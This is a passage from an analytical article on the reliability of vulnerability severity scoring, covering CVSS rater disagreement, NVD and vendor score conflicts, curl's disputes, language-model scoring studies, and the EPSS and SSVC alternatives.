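| Malicious PDF in Chrome | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking app | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Cookie without a protective flag | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

Two users chosen at random would have given the same level only about 41% of the time on average. For the SQL injection flaw, 83% of users gave the majority's answer on a typical metric, but if disagreements on different metrics were unrelated, only about a fifth of users would have agreed with the majority on all eight. Under CISA's 2019 directive, 20 users' ratings would have given a federal agency 15 days to fix this flaw on an internet-facing system, 52 users' ratings would have given it 30 days, and 25 users' ratings would have set no deadline.

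The software version and the cookie flag can each make another attack easier but do no damage alone. FIRST's rules give a flaw with no impact a score of zero, but only 16 of the 196 users gave that score. One participant thought the calculated score was too high and admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector just to lower it, much like the bargaining Shostack described under DREAD.

### The same users nine months later

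In autumn 2021, 59 of the users took a second survey. Each rated two flaws they had rated nine months earlier and two that were new to them, which served as distractors.

| Flaw | Users | Changed severity level | Same user, same level | Two different users, same level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored XSS | 32 | 41% | 59% | 36% |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 34% | 66% | 51% |
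| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 27 | 44% | 56% | 50% |
| Cookie without a protective flag | 27 | 56% | 44% | 32% |

The headline figure of 68% counts users who changed the level they gave to at least one of the two flaws. Of the individual ratings, 43% changed (51 of 118). The two percentages are related almost exactly as they would be if every user was about equally likely to change a rating, so there is no sign that a few erratic people caused the problem. Of the changed ratings, 27 rose and 24 fell, which looks more like noise than like users learning something new or becoming stricter.

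Users matched their own earlier ratings only slightly more often than they matched other people's. For the Acrobat flaw, a user's rating from nine months earlier predicted their new one barely better than another person's rating did. With only 27 to 32 people per flaw, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more, and the users who volunteered for a second survey may not be typical. Still, the results suggest that a good part of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency, and averaging can reduce that part.

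### Experience and documentation

Wunder and colleagues found no effect of years working with CVSS on how many of the contested answers users got right. Users who rated their own knowledge of FIRST's documents highly did no better, and neither did those who had taken FIRST's training course, although only about a dozen had taken it.

Users who consulted the official documents while rating did better by about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly half an extra correct answer out of five. Users who look things up may be more careful, so the survey doesn't prove that reading the documents caused the improvement. The best predictor was how well people answered seven questions about FIRST's rules. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation between users.

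Only about a quarter of the users consulted the documents during their work, and 57 of the 196 had never opened the specification for version 3.1. On average, users answered 46% of the seven questions correctly. FIRST tells raters to assume a reasonable worst case when they judge impact, but 121 users said they usually assumed a realistic scenario. On a separate question, 112 users counted the loss of data as a loss of availability, although under FIRST's rules availability covers only the performance and operation of the software.

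Allodi and colleagues found more benefit from experience. Among the 13 professionals who described their background, each additional year in security lowered the odds of error by 14% on user interaction and 20% on privileges, with no clear effect on the other five metrics. Familiarity with attack techniques roughly halved the odds of error on attack vector and attack complexity. But 13 people is a very small sample for this analysis, and all of them were new to version 3. General security experience may help people who are learning the system, while further years of using it with little feedback on mistakes may not.

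In the survey, 86% of users agreed that CVSS scores differ depending on who calculates them, yet 74% found CVSS useful for managing vulnerabilities. These opinions are compatible because a shared vocabulary can help people explain a flaw to a customer even if the score is unreliable. One participant liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring, much as LeBlanc had defended DREAD as a way to structure a discussion. The survey excluded people who had stopped using CVSS, who would presumably have been less positive.

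### Five databases that largely agreed

The best evidence in favour of CVSS comes from Johnson, Lagerström and colleagues (2018), in *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be Trusted?* They compared scores from five databases: the NVD, IBM's X-Force, the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), Cisco's and CERT/CC's. They concluded that the data were quite trustworthy, apart from a few metrics, and that the NVD was the most accurate of the five and OSVDB the least.

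Their method treats the true value of each metric as unknown, and estimates both that value and how often each database gets it wrong. Suppose several databases are equally accurate and rate a metric with two equally common answers. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, any two will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. A researcher who observes 82% agreement can then infer that each is right 90% of the time.

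This inference assumes that the databases' answers are independent. If one database in this example copied half of its answers from the other, they would agree 91% of the time, and the same calculation would put their accuracy at about 95% instead of the true 90%. Analysts at one database can read another's entries, and they often work from the same vendor's description, so the method probably overestimates accuracy somewhat. A shared misreading of FIRST's rules would also count as correct under this method.

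This objection probably doesn't explain the whole contrast with the surveys. The databases rated flaws of all kinds, while Wunder and colleagues picked hard questions. In version 2, which the databases used, the great majority of flaws had the same answers for attack vector and login, so raters could agree on these without much skill. Version 2 also had no Scope metric and no separate metric for user interaction, two of the three metrics that users found hard in version 3.1. Allodi and colleagues drew their flaws at random, so the choice of cases does not explain the high error rates they found, but their raters were beginners working in a hurry.

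The surveys also tested individuals, while databases have staff who score flaws every day, can look up details and may review one another's work. The users in Wunder and colleagues' survey normally scored in groups too, with a median of three people. Voting would help a little on most contested metrics. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 65% of the time. But only 39% of users gave FIRST's answer on the scope of the XSS flaws, and at that rate a majority of three would be right 34% of the time.

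A team can also become consistent by adopting its own conventions, but other teams may adopt different ones. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that organisations of different types tend to score differently. The findings can therefore all be true. Experienced institutions gave similar answers on most metrics of most flaws, while individual users often disagreed about the severity of common flaws.

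### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 changed two of the three contested metrics. It removed Scope and gave user interaction three possible values: None, Passive and Active. FIRST's specification lists most stored XSS as Passive, because the victim only has to visit a page, and reflected XSS as Active. This addresses the dispute that split users 57 to 40. Attack vector kept its four values, so raters can still disagree about whether a malicious PDF is a Local or a Network attack, though the choice now affects the Acrobat flaw's score much less.

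FIRST also divided attack complexity into two metrics. Attack Complexity now covers defences the attacker has to get around, and the new Attack Requirements metric covers conditions in the target system, such as an exact moment when the attack has to happen. This might help raters agree on flaws like the one in Acrobat, if the users who split 51 to 48 were thinking of different kinds of difficulty.

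No study with a comparable design seems to have tested whether raters agree more under version 4.0. The clearer definitions should help, but raters now score eleven base metrics instead of eight, including six on impact instead of three. Impact was already a major source of disagreement in the 2020–21 survey. For stored XSS, 46 users rated the loss of confidentiality High, 42 rated it Low and nine said there was none. Under version 4.0, they would have to decide where the vulnerable system ends, then make that judgment twice, once for that system and once for any others.

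## When many organisations score the same flaw, 2016 to 2026

For years, most people who wanted a CVSS score looked it up in the NVD. This began to change in 2016, when the CVE program decided to let many more organisations issue CVE records. By mid-2025 there were 458 of these organisations, called CNAs, in 40 countries. A CNA can publish a CVSS vector with each record. Most CNAs are vendors, so they rate flaws in their own products. The NVD's analysts often added a second vector, so many flaws had two public scores that did not always match.

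*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, is the largest comparison of these scores. They collected the version 3.1 vectors published up to January 2025 and found 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and a CNA had scored.

### How often the scores differ

For each flaw, the researchers counted how many of the eight metrics the CNA and the NVD scored differently, then took the median for each CNA. The median was at least one for 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), so these CNAs typically disagreed with the NVD on at least one metric. Disagreement was also common when counted by flaw. In the data for one of the study's regressions, the two Base Scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws (61%).

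Agreement on single metrics was much better. In the study's counts for the 20 largest CNAs, which cover 33,831 flaws, the CNA and the NVD chose different attack vectors for only 5% of flaws but different confidentiality ratings for 26%. Much of the disagreement on confidentiality came from one CNA, the vulnerability database VulDB, which differed from the NVD on 82% of its flaws, compared with 17% for the other 19 CNAs together. Oracle and the NVD differed on at most two of 335 flaws for any single metric.

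Some of this agreement may come from CNAs copying scores that the NVD has already published. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the CNA published its score first as when the NVD did. For vendors, their coefficients imply a ratio of about 2.7.

Different scales add to the disagreement. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared three ratings of the same 2,455 security bugs in the Firefox browser: the original bug report's, the one in the Mozilla security team's public advisory, and the NVD's. The rank correlation with the NVD's ratings, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.62 for Mozilla's advisories but only 0.26 for the original reports. The original reports used a scale meant for all kinds of bug, and 74% of them gave a lower rating than Mozilla's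 security team later did. Yet developers had given 94% of the bugs a priority before that team assessed them.

### One organisation, several answers

A single CNA's scores can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of flaws that one organisation had described in identical words. Microsoft had 291 such groups, and gave differing vectors in 207 of them (71%). This figure overstates the inconsistency, because CNAs often fill in a standard template, and two flaws with the same one-line description may have little else in common. CVE-2024-28907 and CVE-2024-30007, for example, have the same description but different types of weakness.

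The researchers therefore repeated the count for groups that also shared a weakness type and an affected product. Microsoft gave differing vectors in 75 of 159 groups (47%), the NVD in 62 of 159 (39%), and Cisco in only four of 41. A single differing vector makes a whole group count as inconsistent, so these figures don't measure how many flaws were scored wrongly. Flaws that match in description, type and product can also deserve different scores.

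Eight Firefox bug reports provide a small but cleaner test. Croft and colleagues found that each had accidentally received more than one CVE identifier, so the NVD scored it more than once. The scores differed for five of the eight. In one case, the NVD rated one copy Medium and gave the other a score that the researchers classed as Critical.

### Vendors rating their own products

A vendor knows its own code better than anyone at the NVD, but it has reasons to make a flaw look minor. The security company Greenbone calls it an open secret that vendors rate their own flaws conservatively. Other CNAs face the opposite pressure if they run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Reporters may exaggerate the damage because more serious flaws earn larger rewards.

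Zhang and colleagues conclude that when vendors disagree with the NVD, they tend to score 1.2 points higher, while security researchers score 1.1 points lower. Their regression does not quite support this. The 1.2 is the difference between vendors and other CNAs, not between vendors and the NVD. To get the difference from the NVD, one has to add the regression's constant, which is −1.48:

vendor's score − NVD's score ≈ −1.48 + 1.19 = −0.29

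A small correction for description length brings this slightly closer to zero. On these figures, vendors who disagreed with the NVD scored slightly lower than it on average, and researchers scored about two points lower. The regression explains only 12% of the variation, so individual vendors may behave quite differently. Mozilla rated 44% of the Firefox bugs higher than the NVD did, although it used its own scale.

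The NVD's scores lean upward, so slightly lower scores from vendors are not good evidence that vendors play down their flaws. In a reply quoted by the security company Plugin Vulnerabilities (2022), the NVD said that it does not test flaws itself. Where information is missing, unclear or contradictory, its policy is "to represent the worst-case scenario". An analyst who assumes the worst about every metric except scope will score a flaw 9.8.

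### curl against the NVD

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has documented several such scores. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023), he described a flaw that could make curl free the same memory twice. His team had rated it Medium, partly because an attacker would have very little time to exploit it, but the NVD gave it 9.8.

Stenberg disputed the score for CVE-2023-27536 for longer. This flaw could make curl reuse an existing connection with the wrong access rights. The curl team rated it Low, and the NVD gave it 9.8. According to *nvd damage continued* (2023), the NVD lowered this to 7.2 after Stenberg called the score ridiculous. He then proposed two further changes to the vector, which would have lowered the score to 4.4. The NVD accepted one, which brought the score to 5.9, and asked for public evidence for the other. Stenberg replied that curl's source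 code was public and anyone could check.

The NVD cannot simply accept a developer's word that a flaw in their own product is minor. But its analysts had lowered the score by almost four points although the flaw had not changed, which suggests that the original 9.8 reflected how little they knew about the flaw.

By 2024, CISA had taken over much of the work of adding missing scores. It gave 9.1 to CVE-2024-11053, a flaw that could leak a password when curl followed a redirect from one site to another, but only if the user's password file contained an unusual entry. The curl project had rated the flaw Low. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Stenberg writes that he urged CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or less, having got 5.3 from a CVSS calculator. Within 90 minutes, CISA changed the score to 3.4 without explanation.

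The curl project is now its own CNA and refuses to publish CVSS scores. Its security team discusses each flaw and assigns one of four severity levels. The team considered entering made-up scores to stop CISA from adding its own, but decided this would be close to lying. Stenberg mainly argues that curl runs in more than 20 billion installations and no single number can describe what a flaw means for all of them.

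Part of the dispute is about what the rating should measure. Stenberg wants it to reflect how many people use the affected feature, which CVSS deliberately leaves out. He is wrong that CVSS makes it practically impossible for a curl flaw to score Low, since CISA scored one at 3.4. People who know the code can underestimate a flaw too. A reader of his 2023 post reminded him of a flaw that let an attacker overwrite only a single byte, which Red Hat's security team had rated Moderate. Stenberg himself had written in 2016 that attackers could use it to take complete control of a machine.

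### Eight causes of disagreement

To find out why scores differ, Zhang and colleagues showed examples to the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts. They sorted the explanations into eight causes:

1. **Different products.** A company that distributes Linux may turn on extra protection by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in its version.
2. **Different classifications.** Flaws with the same description may have different weakness types or affect different products. The NVD also uses only part of the standard list of weakness types.
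3. **Partly published reasoning.** Some CNAs explain an unusual answer, such as high attack complexity, but not a common one.
4. **Human error.** A CNA may submit wrong or incomplete data, which the NVD then uses for its score.
5. **Thin descriptions.** The text may not say, for example, what access an attacker needs.
6. **Unequal information.** A vendor may have exploit code or internal details that the NVD lacks.
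7. **Different views of the risk.** Attackers can exploit CVE-2024-20509 in a way that depends on exact timing, or in a simpler way that only affects availability. One rater may score the most damaging attack, while another combines the two.
8. **Ambiguous rules.** The CVSS specification itself allows more than one reading.

Several of these causes can affect a single flaw. runC is a program that starts containers, which are packages of software that run on one machine but are meant to stay isolated from it. CVE-2019-5736 lets an attacker inside a container overwrite runC and take over the whole machine. Two analysts who had carried out the attack also scored it for the study. The Base Scores below follow from the published vectors:

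| Source | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Base Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

The sources agreed on the other six metrics. Their scores for attack complexity differed according to which description of the flaw they had used. SUSE and Red Hat used one, and the NVD and Canonical used another. The split may also reflect real differences between products, since SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical each distribute their own version of Linux. The analysts, who agreed with Canonical, had run their attack on Canonical's version.

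Only the analysts rated the privileges required as High, because the attacker must already have full control inside the container. A rater who chose None may have reasoned that the attacker has no account on the machine outside it. Red Hat and the analysts reached the same score for different reasons. All five scores fall in the High severity level, so a team that acts only on that level would not have noticed the dispute.

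Only human error clearly means that someone got the score wrong. If SUSE's version of Linux is harder to attack, 7.5 can be right for SUSE's customers and 8.6 for Canonical's, and forcing the scores to match would make one of them less accurate. When scores differ because one rater had more information, that rater is probably closer to the truth, but the other may have reasoned well from the description.

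Treating every disagreement as noise therefore makes CVSS look less reliable than it is. Nobody knows by how much, because the study assigned causes of disagreement for only 12 flaws, which the researchers chose as illustrations. Thin descriptions and unequal information were each a cause for five of them. Legitimate differences also cause problems if software ignores them. For example, a scanner that takes every score from the NVD will report 8.6 for runC even on a SUSE machine.

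### Whether agreement improved after 2025

Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved. In their data up to January 2025, 48% of CNAs differed from the NVD on a median of at least one metric. From February 2025 to March 2026, 16% did (27 of 174). They suggest that better descriptions may be the reason. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%.

The 48% is lower than the 73% given earlier because its measure also includes flaws that only the CNA had scored, and counts each of them as complete agreement. The researchers justify this by saying that people who look up a flaw use whatever score they find. NVD analysts also told them that when the NVD has analysed a flaw without adding its own score, readers may take this as agreement with the CNA. But the measure also counts flaws that nobody at the NVD has looked at as complete agreement.

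This makes the measure depend heavily on what share of a CNA's flaws the NVD scores. In the older data, the NVD had scored 61% of the flaws that had a CNA score. At that rate, a CNA's median reaches one only if the CNA and the NVD disagree on more than about 82% of the flaws they both scored (0.5 / 0.61). If the NVD scored fewer than half of a CNA's flaws, the median would be zero even if they disagreed on every flaw they both scored. The fall from 48% to 16% could therefore have happened without any improvement in agreement.

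It is unclear whether the NVD scored a smaller share. NIST says that it analysed a record number of flaws in 2025, while the security company Recorded Future says that the NVD's independent analysis narrowed that year. VulDB's median stayed at three, so the NVD must still have scored at least half of VulDB's flaws. The evidence on descriptions is also mixed. Among flaws with identical descriptions of 10 to 30 words, inconsistent scoring became more common after 2025. Comparing only flaws that both sides had scored would settle the question, but the study does not give that figure for the later period.

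### NIST stops giving a second score

That comparison will be harder to make in future, because NIST announced on April 15, 2026 that the NVD would no longer routinely score a flaw if the CNA had already done so. NIST said this would "reduce duplication of effort". It also limited its detailed analysis to three groups of flaws, which SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* lists as those in the KEV catalog, those in software that federal agencies use, and those in software that a US executive order defines as critical. Most flaws published before March 2026 that were still waiting for analysis went into a "Not Scheduled" category.

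For many flaws, the vendor's score will now be the only one. A security specialist quoted by SecureWorld welcomed this and advised teams to trust the vendor. Greenbone objected that the NVD had been an independent check on companies with a conflict of interest.

The loss in accuracy may be small, because the NVD's analysts often knew less than the CNA and assumed the worst, as they did with curl. The larger loss is that nobody will be able to see where the two disagree. A second score of 9.8 beside a vendor's 5.0 gave a security team a reason to look more closely, even when the 9.8 was wrong. Researchers also need duplicate scores to measure agreement.

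Users can still email NIST to ask for a second score. But they will mostly ask about scores they already doubt, so the results will not show how reliable scores are in general. A small random sample would be better for that. If NIST rescored 400 randomly chosen flaws a year without looking at the CNA's scores, it could estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points.

### Scores from language models

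NIST is considering more automation. In August 2026 it asked the public 30 questions about how the NVD should use AI, with answers due by October 13 (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested how well language models can do the scoring. They gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and asked for the eight metrics. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the vector in the public CVE record. GPT-5 did best, with 79% of its answers correct, and Llama 3.3 did worst, with 66%. The table compares them with a rater who always gives the most common answer. The last column shows how often the 20 largest CNAs agreed with the NVD, calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues published:

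| Metric | Most common answer | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5 | CNA and NVD agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | 73% | 79% | 88% | 95% |
| Attack complexity | 84% | 78% | 85% | 89% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 59% | 72% | 82% |
| User interaction | 63% | 78% | 89% | 90% |
| Scope | 68% | 69% | 77% | 86% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 56% | 76% | 74% |
| Integrity | 37% | 56% | 78% | 78% |
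| Availability | 40% | 51% | 68% | 77% |

The two studies used different flaws, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. Still, GPT-5 matched the published answer on confidentiality and integrity about as often as the NVD matched the CNA. It did much worse than the NVD on privileges, scope and availability. On attack complexity, it was only slightly more accurate than answering "Low" every time.

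A vector is correct only if all eight metrics are correct. If GPT-5's errors on different metrics were independent, it would get the whole vector right for about 15% of flaws. The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on difficult flaws.

Combining the models hardly helped. The best method raised average accuracy from 78.6% to 79.5%, as one would expect if the models share most of their errors. All six gave a wrong answer on availability for 28.7% of the flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute the errors to descriptions that leave out important details. Newer models may interpret the same text better, but they cannot recover details it omits. In some of the "errors", the model may have been right and the public record wrong.

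Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers included each flaw's CVE number, because the models reproduced the published vector from their training data. The researchers removed the numbers for the main test, but some of the descriptions may still have been in the training data, which could inflate the results.

Another approach is to score the code itself. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* tested small models that a company can run on its own machines, without sending confidential code to an outside provider. The most reliable of them, CodeLlama2-7B, had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical error of about 2.6 points, which is more than the width of the High band. But the models received no more than 300 characters of code for each flaw and were far weaker than the best models available in 2026.

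### Learning one source's habits

A model that learns from published scores also learns the scorers' habits. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an earlier model, CVSS-BERT, and tested it against the scores of different CNAs. Its accuracy in predicting the user interaction metric fell by about 40% on scores from Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites.

The model had not necessarily become worse at reading descriptions, because its measured accuracy also depends on whose scores are used as the standard. Wordfence and the NVD disagreed on user interaction for 957 of the 2,132 flaws they both scored, or 45%, so a model that copied the NVD perfectly would be marked wrong on 45% of these flaws if Wordfence's scores were the standard.

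Croft and colleagues found a similar problem with Firefox. They trained models to predict severity from a description and scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used the original bug reports scored 0.18 when predicting the severity given in those same reports, and 0.04 when predicting the severity in Mozilla's advisories. That is a fall of 77%, though the first score was already poor. Using another source's ratings did not always lower the score. Mozilla's descriptions predicted the NVD's ratings (0.23) better than they predicted Mozilla's own (0.16).

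These problems also affect published research. Zhang and colleagues read 100 papers that mentioned CVSS, published at seven leading security and software conferences from 2021 to 2025. They judged that the results of 25 could change substantially if the scores came from a different source.

A more basic weakness of scoring from descriptions alone, for people as well as models, is that the flaw described may not exist. In the summer of 2026, someone published 55 supposed vulnerabilities on GitHub, many of them in the database program SQLite. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, 54 were inventions written by AI, yet they reached the NVD. One had a listed score of 9.8. Red Hat first gave it 10.0 and then lowered it to 7.6, according to the security company JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*. JFrog's researchers discovered the problem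 by looking for the faulty code, which did not exist in the versions named, and by running the supposed exploits, which did nothing. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, then appears to have rejected the whole batch, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*.

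## Replacing the score: EPSS and SSVC, 2019 to 2026

Two alternatives to ranking flaws by CVSS score appeared in 2019. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model instead of a human rater to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It addresses the complaint that severity predicts attacks poorly, which Allodi and Massacci's case-control study had documented. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst answers a few coarse questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into an action rather than a number. This avoids the arithmetic on ordered categories for which the CVSS formula had been criticized.

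### How EPSS makes a forecast

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, also hosts the group that develops EPSS. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which uses 1,477 facts about each flaw. More than 1,000 of these record whose product has the flaw. The others include its age, its type, phrases from its description, its CVSS metrics, how often people mention it on Twitter, whether anyone has published exploit code and whether it is in the KEV catalog.

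The model is trained on records of attempted attacks. Four organisations supply data from decoy machines and from sensors that check network traffic for the patterns of known attacks. A flaw counts as exploited on a given day if any of the four recorded an attempt, even if the attempt failed or the target did not have the flaw. From July 2016 to December 2022, they recorded attempts on 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws.

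The developers fit a series of decision trees to these records, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The trees produce a probability, which the developers update daily. Two teams that look up the same flaw on the same day get the same probability, so they cannot disagree in the way that CVSS users do. Some of that disagreement still affects the probability, because the inputs include CVSS metrics.

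### Performance from version 1 to version 5

EPSS began publishing daily scores in January 2021 with version 1, which had only 16 inputs so that it could run in a spreadsheet. It forecast attacks in the first year after a flaw's publication. Version 2 followed in 2022 with 1,164 inputs. Its forecast covered 30 days because most teams plan their patching about a month ahead.

Jacobs and colleagues compared the first three versions by making forecasts for December 1, 2022, and checking them against the attempts recorded over the next 30 days. For each system, they used the cut-off that gave the best balance of precision and recall:

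| System | Cut-off | Share of all flaws selected | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS version 3 | 9.7 | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| EPSS version 1 | 0.20 | 2.9% | 31.1% | 43.0% |
| EPSS version 2 | 0.16 | 4.0% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| EPSS version 3 | 0.36 | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

A team could also use EPSS to do less work for the same recall. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws but required about 110,000 fixes. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.088 or more would have covered the same share with just under 14,000 fixes.

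The developers also checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, attackers try to exploit about 10% of the flaws that get a forecast of 0.1. Forecasts and outcomes matched closely. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attempt, 0 for none), was 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call very low. A low Brier score is easy to get when events are rare. Attackers targeted about 4% of flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04, more than twice the model's score.

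This test is easier than the problem a team faces with a new flaw. The sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 flaws that December, nearly two-thirds as many as in the whole six and a half years. Attackers evidently return to the same flaws month after month, as the work-averse theory implies, so much of the model's success may come from recognising flaws already attacked for years.

Version 3 became slightly less accurate over the next two years. Version 4 replaced it in March 2025 and added data on malware and on attacks detected on individual computers, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now trains the model. The company released version 5 on June 15, 2026. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random guess would get about 0.025. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data.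 Version 3 scored 0.78 in 2022, apparently on the same scale, but the flaws and the attack records have changed too much since then to compare the scores.

All of these figures come from the model's developers.

### What EPSS counts as an attack

One of SSVC's designers, who also belonged to the EPSS group, criticised EPSS version 2 in a post for CERT/CC (2022). The author argued that EPSS counted a flaw as "exploited in the wild" only if a sensor on the network of a customer of one of two security companies had matched a known attack pattern. Only about 10% of catalogued flaws had such a pattern, so the rest could never count as exploited, however often attackers used them. The forecasts probably suited ordinary office networks, but EPSS fairly consistently gave low scores to flaws in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to be using.

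Later versions draw on more sources, which should reduce this problem. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that version 3's sensors were still biased towards detecting network attacks, and that the sensor data could not be used to distinguish criminals from researchers running tests.

The post's other main complaint was that EPSS is opaque. Only a handful of people could see the code and data, and most members of the group that develops EPSS could not. EPSS users have no equivalent of the CVSS vector to explain a surprising score. The forecasts also depend on companies continuing to donate data.

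EPSS forecasts the chance that a sensor somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit a flaw, which is also easy to misread as the chance of an attack on a particular machine. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the forecasts for all the flaws on one machine. If a server has 20 flaws with a forecast of 2% each, and they are independent, the chance that a sensor somewhere will record an attempt on at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance of an attack on that server is presumably far lower, and EPSS does not estimate it.

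### One flaw in CISA's decision tree

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, introduced SSVC a year after their white paper against the CVSS formula. They gave software suppliers, who write patches, a different decision tree from the organisations that install them. CISA (2022) published its own tree for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Like Microsoft's bug bar, it fixes the outcome of every combination of answers in advance. There are 36 combinations and four outcomes:

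- **Track:** fix the flaw in the normal update cycle.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch the flaw more closely.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than usual.
- **Act:** involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible.

CVE-2025-68613, the flaw that dropped off the simulated CVSS list when the NVD rated it 8.8, affects n8n, a program for automating office tasks. Someone with an account can use the flaw to run their own code. CISA's answers to three of the tree's four questions appear in the flaw's public record, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025):

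1. **Are attackers using it?** Active. CISA gave this answer on March 3, 2026.
2. **Can attackers automate the attack?** No. CISA's guide says that having to log in usually prevents this.
3. **How much control does the attacker gain?** Total.

The fourth question, which each organisation has to answer for itself, is how much the affected system matters. The answer is Low if the software does little for the organisation's essential work and a break-in would do the public little harm. It is High if the software directly provides an essential function or the harm would be irreversible, and Medium otherwise. A company that uses n8n to send staff reminders might answer Low, and a hospital that uses it to pass on urgent test results might answer High.

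With the second and third answers fixed, the tree gives these actions:

| Are attackers using it? | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence, and no public exploit code | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public exploit code only | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Track | Attend | Act |

The company can therefore wait for its next routine update even though attackers are using the flaw, while the hospital has to act at once. This is a better reason for two ratings to differ than most of those behind differing CVSS scores. The answer to the second question is less certain. The flaw's record links to a report by the security company Akamai on malware that targets n8n, and another analyst might take that report as a sign that attackers had automated the attack. Changing the answer to Yes would change the bottom row to Attend, Act and Act.

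### Whether SSVC analysts agree

SSVC's designers tested agreement before releasing the first version, which few makers of rating systems have done. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes the test. Six analysts rated nine flaws twice, once as the supplier and once as an organisation using the software. The designers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters:

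| Judgment | Kappa | Largest gap between two analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of exploitation | 0.81 | 1 step out of 2 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 | 1 out of 1 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.48 | 1 out of 2 |
| Value to the supplier | 0.26 | 1 out of 1 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 | 2 out of 4 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 | 2 out of 4 |
| Final action, as user | 0.30 | 2 out of 3 |
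| Final action, as supplier | 0.23 | 1 out of 3 |

The analysts agreed well on whether attackers were using a flaw, which they could mostly read off the information sheet. They agreed little on mission and safety, the kind of judgment that moves the n8n flaw from Track to Act. Kappa somewhat understates agreement on these two questions because it treats a one-step difference on a five-level scale as complete disagreement. But kappas were also low for the final actions, which SSVC is meant to produce.

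The conditions should have favoured agreement. Five of the six analysts had designed the system, and all six worked from the same description of each flaw and of the organisation. They also discussed their differences, and could amend their answers, before anyone calculated kappa. However, the test covered only nine flaws, and the designers made about ten changes in response to the results without repeating the test. The changes included replacing the question about value to the supplier and adding advice on judging mission and safety.

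*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of SSVC as much more reproducible than the first, but cites no measurement of agreement. The second version's definitions are clearer, so the claim may be right.

### Four systems and 600 Microsoft flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compares CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on the 600 Microsoft flaws, which date from April to July 2024. The Exploitability Index uses a neural network to estimate from a flaw's description how likely attackers are to exploit it. EPSS had no score yet for 142 of the 600 flaws.

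The systems agreed little, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair. The researchers calculated kappa by dividing each system's scale into equal bands and checking whether two systems put a flaw in the same band. This method almost guarantees a kappa near zero for EPSS, because nearly all its probabilities fall in the lowest band while most CVSS scores fall in the upper half.

Comparing the order of the flaws is fairer, and by this measure CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with EPSS and the Exploitability Index. The four systems still agreed poorly on the highest-ranked flaws, with only five appearing in the top 100 of all four. Because the researchers included every flaw tied for last place in these lists, the CVSS list had at least 198 flaws and one of the SSVC lists at least 279. Random lists of those lengths would have had about three flaws in common.

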